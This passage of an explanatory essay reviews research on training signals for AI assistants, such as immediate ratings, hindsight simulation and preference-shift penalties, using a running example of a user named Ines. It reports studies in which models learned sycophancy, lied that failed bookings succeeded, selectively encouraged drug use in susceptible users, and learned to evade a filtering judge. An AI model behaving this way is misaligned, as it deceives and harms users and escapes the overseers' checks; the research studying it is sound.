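Matching the rules to actual training methods is harder. Recommenders trained on clicks come close to real-time reward, because people click on what they want at that moment. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) resembles final reward if each word counts as a step, because raters judge a reply after reading all of it, when it may already have influenced them. RLHF resembles myopic reward if each whole reply counts as a step. Learning a user's wishes first, then training the AI to satisfy them over long simulated conversations,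 resembles initial reward.

These matches depend on strong assumptions, for example that the system can tell a person's cognitive state, and that people in the same state change in the same way. When hired strangers do the rating, training directly rewards the model for influencing them, not Ines. But the model could still learn flattery from the raters' choices and then flatter her.

Training usually treats disagreement between raters as noise. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether ratings instead shift with the rater's state. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues argue that people often answer without having an opinion or make one up on the spot. In two datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was biased in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness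 for 18.6% of prompts.

A reward learned from such data may not represent any version of any one person. Carroll and colleagues compare it to a privileged reward whose θ\* is an accidental mixture of many people in many moods. They expect it would still create incentives to influence people, because a fixed reward avoids those incentives only if it happens to balance a person's different preferences in the right way.

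*Targeted Manipulation & Deception* (Carroll, 2024) describes an experiment in which a safety-trained model was trained further to get a thumbs up from users. The model's reward went up, and in rare cases it began to behave harmfully, including towards a user with a drug addiction. Developers who watched only the reward would have thought the training was going well.

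## Training signals that might respect legitimate change

If a model's ratings can rise while it treats some users worse, developers need to reward something other than the rating a user gives right after a reply. A better signal would reward the assistant for showing Ines the clause in variant A, but not for the flattery in B or for a letter she sends out of exhaustion in C. Researchers have proposed several candidates and tested some, mostly in simulations.

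### Approval straight after a conversation

Flattery can distort people's judgement and still earn high ratings. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) first compared replies from 11 language models with replies from people on 11,587 prompts, most of them about personal or social problems. Among replies that took a side, the models' replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do 49% more often, on average, than people's did. The prompts included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum in which someone described a quarrel and readers voted that the writer was in the wrong. The models endorsed the writer's behaviour in 51% of these cases.

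Three experiments with 2,405 participants then tested how such replies affect people. In one, 800 people spent eight turns discussing a real quarrel from their own lives with a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it. On a seven-point scale, those who talked with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right than the others did, and about half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also trusted the model more, thought its replies were better and were 13% more inclined to use it again.

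Nobody else judged who was at fault in those quarrels, so the endorsing model may have rightly reassured some people. The other two experiments avoid this problem by having 1,605 people imagine being someone whom Reddit readers had judged to be in the wrong. The endorsing replies raised these people's sense of being right even more.

The experiments had no neutral model, because people tended to read neutral replies as endorsement. The gap in ratings may therefore have arisen because flattery raised them or because disapproval lowered them. This matters little for training, because the flattering reply is rated higher either way.

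Ratings are also a poor measure of how much a reply influences someone. Participants in a study by Cheng and colleagues rated a reply lower when told it came from an AI than when told it came from a person, but it changed their judgement just as much.

The 11 models included GPT-4o and others that are now old. Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models*, reviewed the research up to October 2026 and found few comparable measurements for the newest models. They also describe an experiment that trained five models to sound warmer. The warmer models' error rates on consequential tasks were 10 to 30 percentage points higher, and the models affirmed false beliefs more often, especially when the user sounded sad. Their scores on standard tests didn't change, so developers who relied on those tests would have missed the increase in errors.

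### How a model learns to target susceptible users

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) describes the experiment in which a model learned harmful behaviour from users' thumbs up. The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta, on ratings from simulated users and repeated the process several times.

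In one setting, users asked a model for help with a booking, but the booking tool failed. They couldn't see the failure, and they tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded, or to suggest that the trip might not be a good idea.

In another setting, which resembles variant B, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, such as try smoking. If they did it, the simulation gave them a pleasant experience, which raised their later ratings. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks. Williams and colleagues accept that this set-up is unrealistic, since real people often have bad experiences straight away. But it may be more realistic for a choice like taking a well-paid job abroad, where people may well enjoy the first month.

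The most worrying result comes from therapy-like conversations in which only 2% of the simulated users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour such as drug use. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encourage them, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A reviewer who read 50 random conversations would have a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) of seeing none with a susceptible user. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't detect the behaviour either. But a model playing a susceptible user may be easier to exploit than a real person.

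### Hindsight simulation

A user who rates advice straight away is partly rating a prediction. If Ines gives the conversation in variant B a thumbs up, it is because she expects to like living abroad, and the assistant has shaped that expectation. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) try to remove this influence on the rating by showing people what happens next before asking for one.

They distinguish two ways of valuing a conversation. Its foresight value uses the user's own expectations once the conversation is over:

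foresight value = sum of (probability the user gives an outcome × its value to her).

Its hindsight value takes the probabilities from a world model, which here is a language model that predicts what would happen:

hindsight value = sum of (probability the world model gives an outcome × its value to her).

Suppose a comfortable flat abroad is worth 10 to Ines and a cramped one −10. After an hour of one-sided talk, she thinks she has a 90% chance of a comfortable flat, so the foresight value is 9 − 1 = 8. A world model with data on rents puts the chance at 40%, so the hindsight value is 4 − 6 = −2. The assistant can raise the foresight value by making her more optimistic, but this won't raise the hindsight value as long as the world model's predictions don't use the conversation.

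The training works as follows.

1. A simulated customer, played by a language model, talks with two versions of a chatbot and decides what to buy in each case.
2. The world model reports what happened, for example whether the television the customer bought has the resolution they needed.
3. Only then does the customer say which chatbot gave the better service.
4. The researchers train the chatbot on these choices in the usual way.

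Liang and colleagues tested this on shopping, restaurant recommendations and advice about online courses. The customer always chose from three options and had a firm requirement, such as 8K resolution for a television. Only the chatbot could see each option's features. In the shopping task, buying nothing scored 0 and buying something that didn't meet the requirement scored −1. Buying a suitable option scored the price of the cheapest suitable option divided by the price paid, so the best possible score was 1.

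Training one version of the shopping chatbot on immediate ratings produced an average satisfaction of 0.97 on a scale from −1 to 1, but an average utility of −0.71. Customers were very happy with purchases that mostly didn't meet their needs. Training with hindsight lowered satisfaction to 0.41 and raised utility to 0.18. In the restaurant and course tasks, training on immediate ratings also raised satisfaction and lowered utility, and training with hindsight improved utility substantially.

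A study with 200 people then compared two trained shopping chatbots. Participants rated the service after deciding whether to buy. Buyers then learned whether the item met the requirement, and participants gave a second rating. Finally, buyers chose whether to keep or return the item, and returning it counted as regret.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
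| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings are almost the same, so developers who saw only those could not have told which chatbot was misleading people.

Looking further ahead brings the rating closer to the truth. Suppose each step into the future counts γ times as much as the step before, and the rewards for single steps differ by at most w. Liang and colleagues prove that hindsight covering N steps misjudges the difference in value between two chatbots by at most

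γᴺ⁺¹ × w / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.9 and w = 1, the possible error is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50.

This proof assumes that the user's preferences don't change. That is reasonable for someone who needs an 8K television both before and after talking to the chatbot. Hindsight corrects a false expectation about the television, and it could correct Ines's false expectations about rents in the same way. But in variant B she may also have come to care more about her career than about her parents. The method has no rule for whether the simulated year abroad should be rated by Ines as she was at eight o'clock or as she was at nine. If Ines at nine rates it, she may see the rents and approve anyway, and training would then reward the flattery that changed her.

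A model can also exploit what the simulation leaves out. In one example from the paper, a customer needed a dishwasher with adjustable racks, and two were available, at $770 and $950. The chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the more expensive one and said that nothing else was suitable. The customer bought it and would later find that its racks were adjustable, as promised. The simulation covered only the dishwasher the customer had bought, so nobody learned about the cheaper one. Similarly, a simulated year abroad might go well without showing Ines what she would have had at home.

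Developers mainly need a world model that predicts ordinary life reasonably well. It doesn't have to be better than the assistant, since utility was still 0.12 when the shopping chatbot's own underlying model made the predictions. But if the world model and the assistant learned from the same optimistic accounts of emigration, they would make the same mistakes about it.

### Delayed ratings

Developers could also wait for real outcomes. They might ask Ines for a rating at the end of the hour, the next afternoon and a year later. The next-afternoon rating would easily catch variant C. Waiting longer would reveal problems that hadn't appeared in a simulation.

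But a rating after a year has the same fault as final reward, since it would reward the flattery in variant B. An assistant trained this way might learn to encourage steps that are hard to undo, since people often adapt to what they can't change. Developers would also hear only from people who answered, and someone who had a miserable year and cancelled her subscription might never see the question.

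A better version would ask her the next day, after a separate model had told her what the assistant left out. This would give her a night's sleep and some of the benefits of hindsight before she had built a life around the decision. Developers would need a separate model that could find the missing facts. The assistant could undermine this method by preparing her to dismiss the facts, for instance by saying that timid people always bring up the rents.

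### Penalties for unnatural change

None of these ratings directly measures whether the assistant changed what Ines cares about. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) add a measure of preference change to a recommender's score. They train a model on records of what users saw and clicked, then use it to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They also predict "natural" change, which is how preferences would develop if the recommender chose items at random.

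The recommender then gets credit at each step for how much an item appeals to three versions of the user:

score = value to the user now + value to the user at the start + value to the user after natural change.

An item that appeals only to someone the recommender has already changed scores well on the first term and badly on the others. The table shows total scores over ten steps with simulated users.

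| | User now | User at the start | User after natural change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recommender | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Penalised recommender | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The ordinary recommender here, which plans over many steps, pushed users towards tastes that made their clicks more predictable. The gains in the last two columns aren't surprising, since the second recommender trained on those measures. Its loss of only about 30% of its value to present users is more informative. The method also worked nearly as well when training used the learned model of users instead of the simulated users. But the researchers designed the simulation so that changing users' preferences would benefit the recommender, and they acknowledge that real preferences probably develop in more complicated ways.

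For Ines, the score depends almost entirely on the prediction of natural change. Suppose she rates the resignation letter −6 at eight o'clock and +8 at nine. If she would still have rated it −6 after an hour alone, the letter scores 8 − 6 − 6 = −4. A negative score is right for variant B but wrong for variant A, where she learned about the clause. If she would have found the clause herself, the letter in variant A scores 8 − 6 + 8 = 10. So the signal rewards the assistant for information only if Ines would have found it anyway. Carroll and colleagues accept that their penalty will count some harmless changes as suspicious.

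A conversation also has no obvious equivalent of a random recommender, because random replies would be useless. Developers could instead follow people who make similar decisions without AI, but such people may become hard to find and may differ from those who use AI. The score also measures only whether the items shown would have appealed to the unchanged user, so it would miss a change the model made to values that the current conversation never touches.

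### Objectives that ignore gains from influence

Developers could stop the assistant from gaining by changing the user's preferences, instead of penalising the change itself. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* proposes scoring each action as if the user's preferences had developed the way they would have under some default action. In its simplest example, a robot has to fetch an ice cream. A long path earns 1 point and a short one earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary robot pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. The modified robot scores every plan as if the person were still on the path, so it gains nothing by pushing and takes the long path.

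If the person falls in by accident, the robot accepts the new situation and takes the short path. If Ines changed her mind after talking to a friend, an assistant trained this way would serve her new view instead of her old plan, because it hadn't gained by causing the change.

It would do the same after a change it had caused by accident, for example by praising everyone out of habit. The method is therefore safe only if preferences are "stable", meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm them. In a simulated news service whose users came to like whatever topics they saw, the method slowed the drift in their tastes with little loss of accuracy. Even a recommender that picked topics at random caused some drift, so removing the incentive to influence users couldn't prevent it altogether.

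Designers also have to decide which parts of Ines to protect. If they protect only her values, the assistant in variant A gets credit for correcting a belief, but an assistant that misleads her about rents without changing her values gets credit too. If they also protect her beliefs, neither gets that credit. A model could learn to change people through whatever its designers left unprotected.

The data are hard to get because developers must estimate how someone's preferences would have developed after a reply she never received. Experiments alone can't show this beyond a single step, so developers have to rely on simulations or further assumptions.

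### Ratings from both selves

Developers could also collect a rating from Ines before the conversation and another afterwards. The penalised recommender comes close to this, since its score includes both her initial and her current preferences. If her ratings are −6 before and 8 afterwards, their sum is 2, which rewards the letter. Using the lower rating gives −6, which lets her earlier self veto the letter, as in the test that requires both selves to approve. Variants A and B get the same score under either method.

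Separating them requires an earlier rating from someone who knows the facts, as in the more sensible version of that test. Ines can't go back to eight o'clock, but developers could give people with similar plans a neutral fact sheet instead of a conversation, then ask them to rate the letter. Their ratings would show what people like Ines tend to think, though not what she would have thought.

The assistant could game the earlier rating if it had any part in collecting it. For example, it might start the conversation by asking "Are you open to something bold?" and record a polite yes. It could also learn to write bland replies that no user would object to, either before or after the conversation. Developers would do better to collect the first rating before the assistant says anything, and to have someone other than the assistant prepare the facts.

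### Scoring the conversation itself

The remaining option is to have a second model judge the conversation and lower its score for manipulation, whatever the user thought of it. This is the easiest signal to collect because it needs only the transcript and the judge. Williams and colleagues tried it as a safeguard, using GPT-4o-mini to inspect the simulated conversations and remove harmful ones before the next round of training. They tested four versions, including one that gave the judge written principles and one that used the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do.

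The filters often reduced harmful behaviour, but none was clearly the best. In the booking task, filtering stopped the model from lying about whether bookings had succeeded, but the model learned instead to talk users out of booking, which the judge was less likely to detect. In the therapy-like conversations, the judge removed most of the harmful examples, yet training on the remaining borderline ones still taught the model harmful behaviour. Adding ordinary safety data didn't help much, even when it made up three quarters of the training material.

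GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and a stronger judge would miss less. But the assistant in training would probably be stronger too, and no judge can detect that the rents are missing unless it has information about them. The judge's standard also matters. Wu and colleagues point out that counting stock phrases measures style, whereas finding sycophancy requires comparing what a model endorsed with what the situation warranted. A judge that counted compliments in variant B would train the assistant to stop praising Ines but keep omitting information.

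### How the signals treat Ines

The table illustrates the reasoning above and contains no experimental results. Assuming Ines sends the letter that night in all three variants, it shows whether each signal would reward the assistant for the conversation and the letter together. Ideally, a signal would reward the assistant in A but not in B or C.

| Signal | Variant A | Variant B | Variant C |
|---|---|---|---|
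| Immediate rating | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Simulated hindsight | Yes | Only if her values have changed | No, if it covers the next day |
| Rating after a year | Yes | Yes | No |
| Next-day rating, with the missing facts | Yes | Only if the facts don't sway her | No |
| Penalty for unnatural change | Only if she would have found the clause herself | No | Yes, if tiredness alone would have changed her mind |
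| No credit for influence | Only if beliefs are unprotected | Only if her beliefs changed and are unprotected | Yes, if tiredness alone would have changed her mind |
| Both selves, with the earlier one informed | Yes | Only if the facts wouldn't have kept her at home | No |
| Judge of methods | Yes | Only if the judge doesn't know what is missing | Yes |

The signal that uses both selves does well here partly because none of the variants includes a legitimate change of value. Suppose Ines had arrived indifferent to her parents, and an honest conversation had led her to care about them. Her earlier self might have vetoed that change even if she had known all the facts. The penalty would then count against the change, and an assistant that got no credit for influence would gain nothing by helping her make it. A competent judge of methods would reward the conversation, and so would Ines the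 next day.
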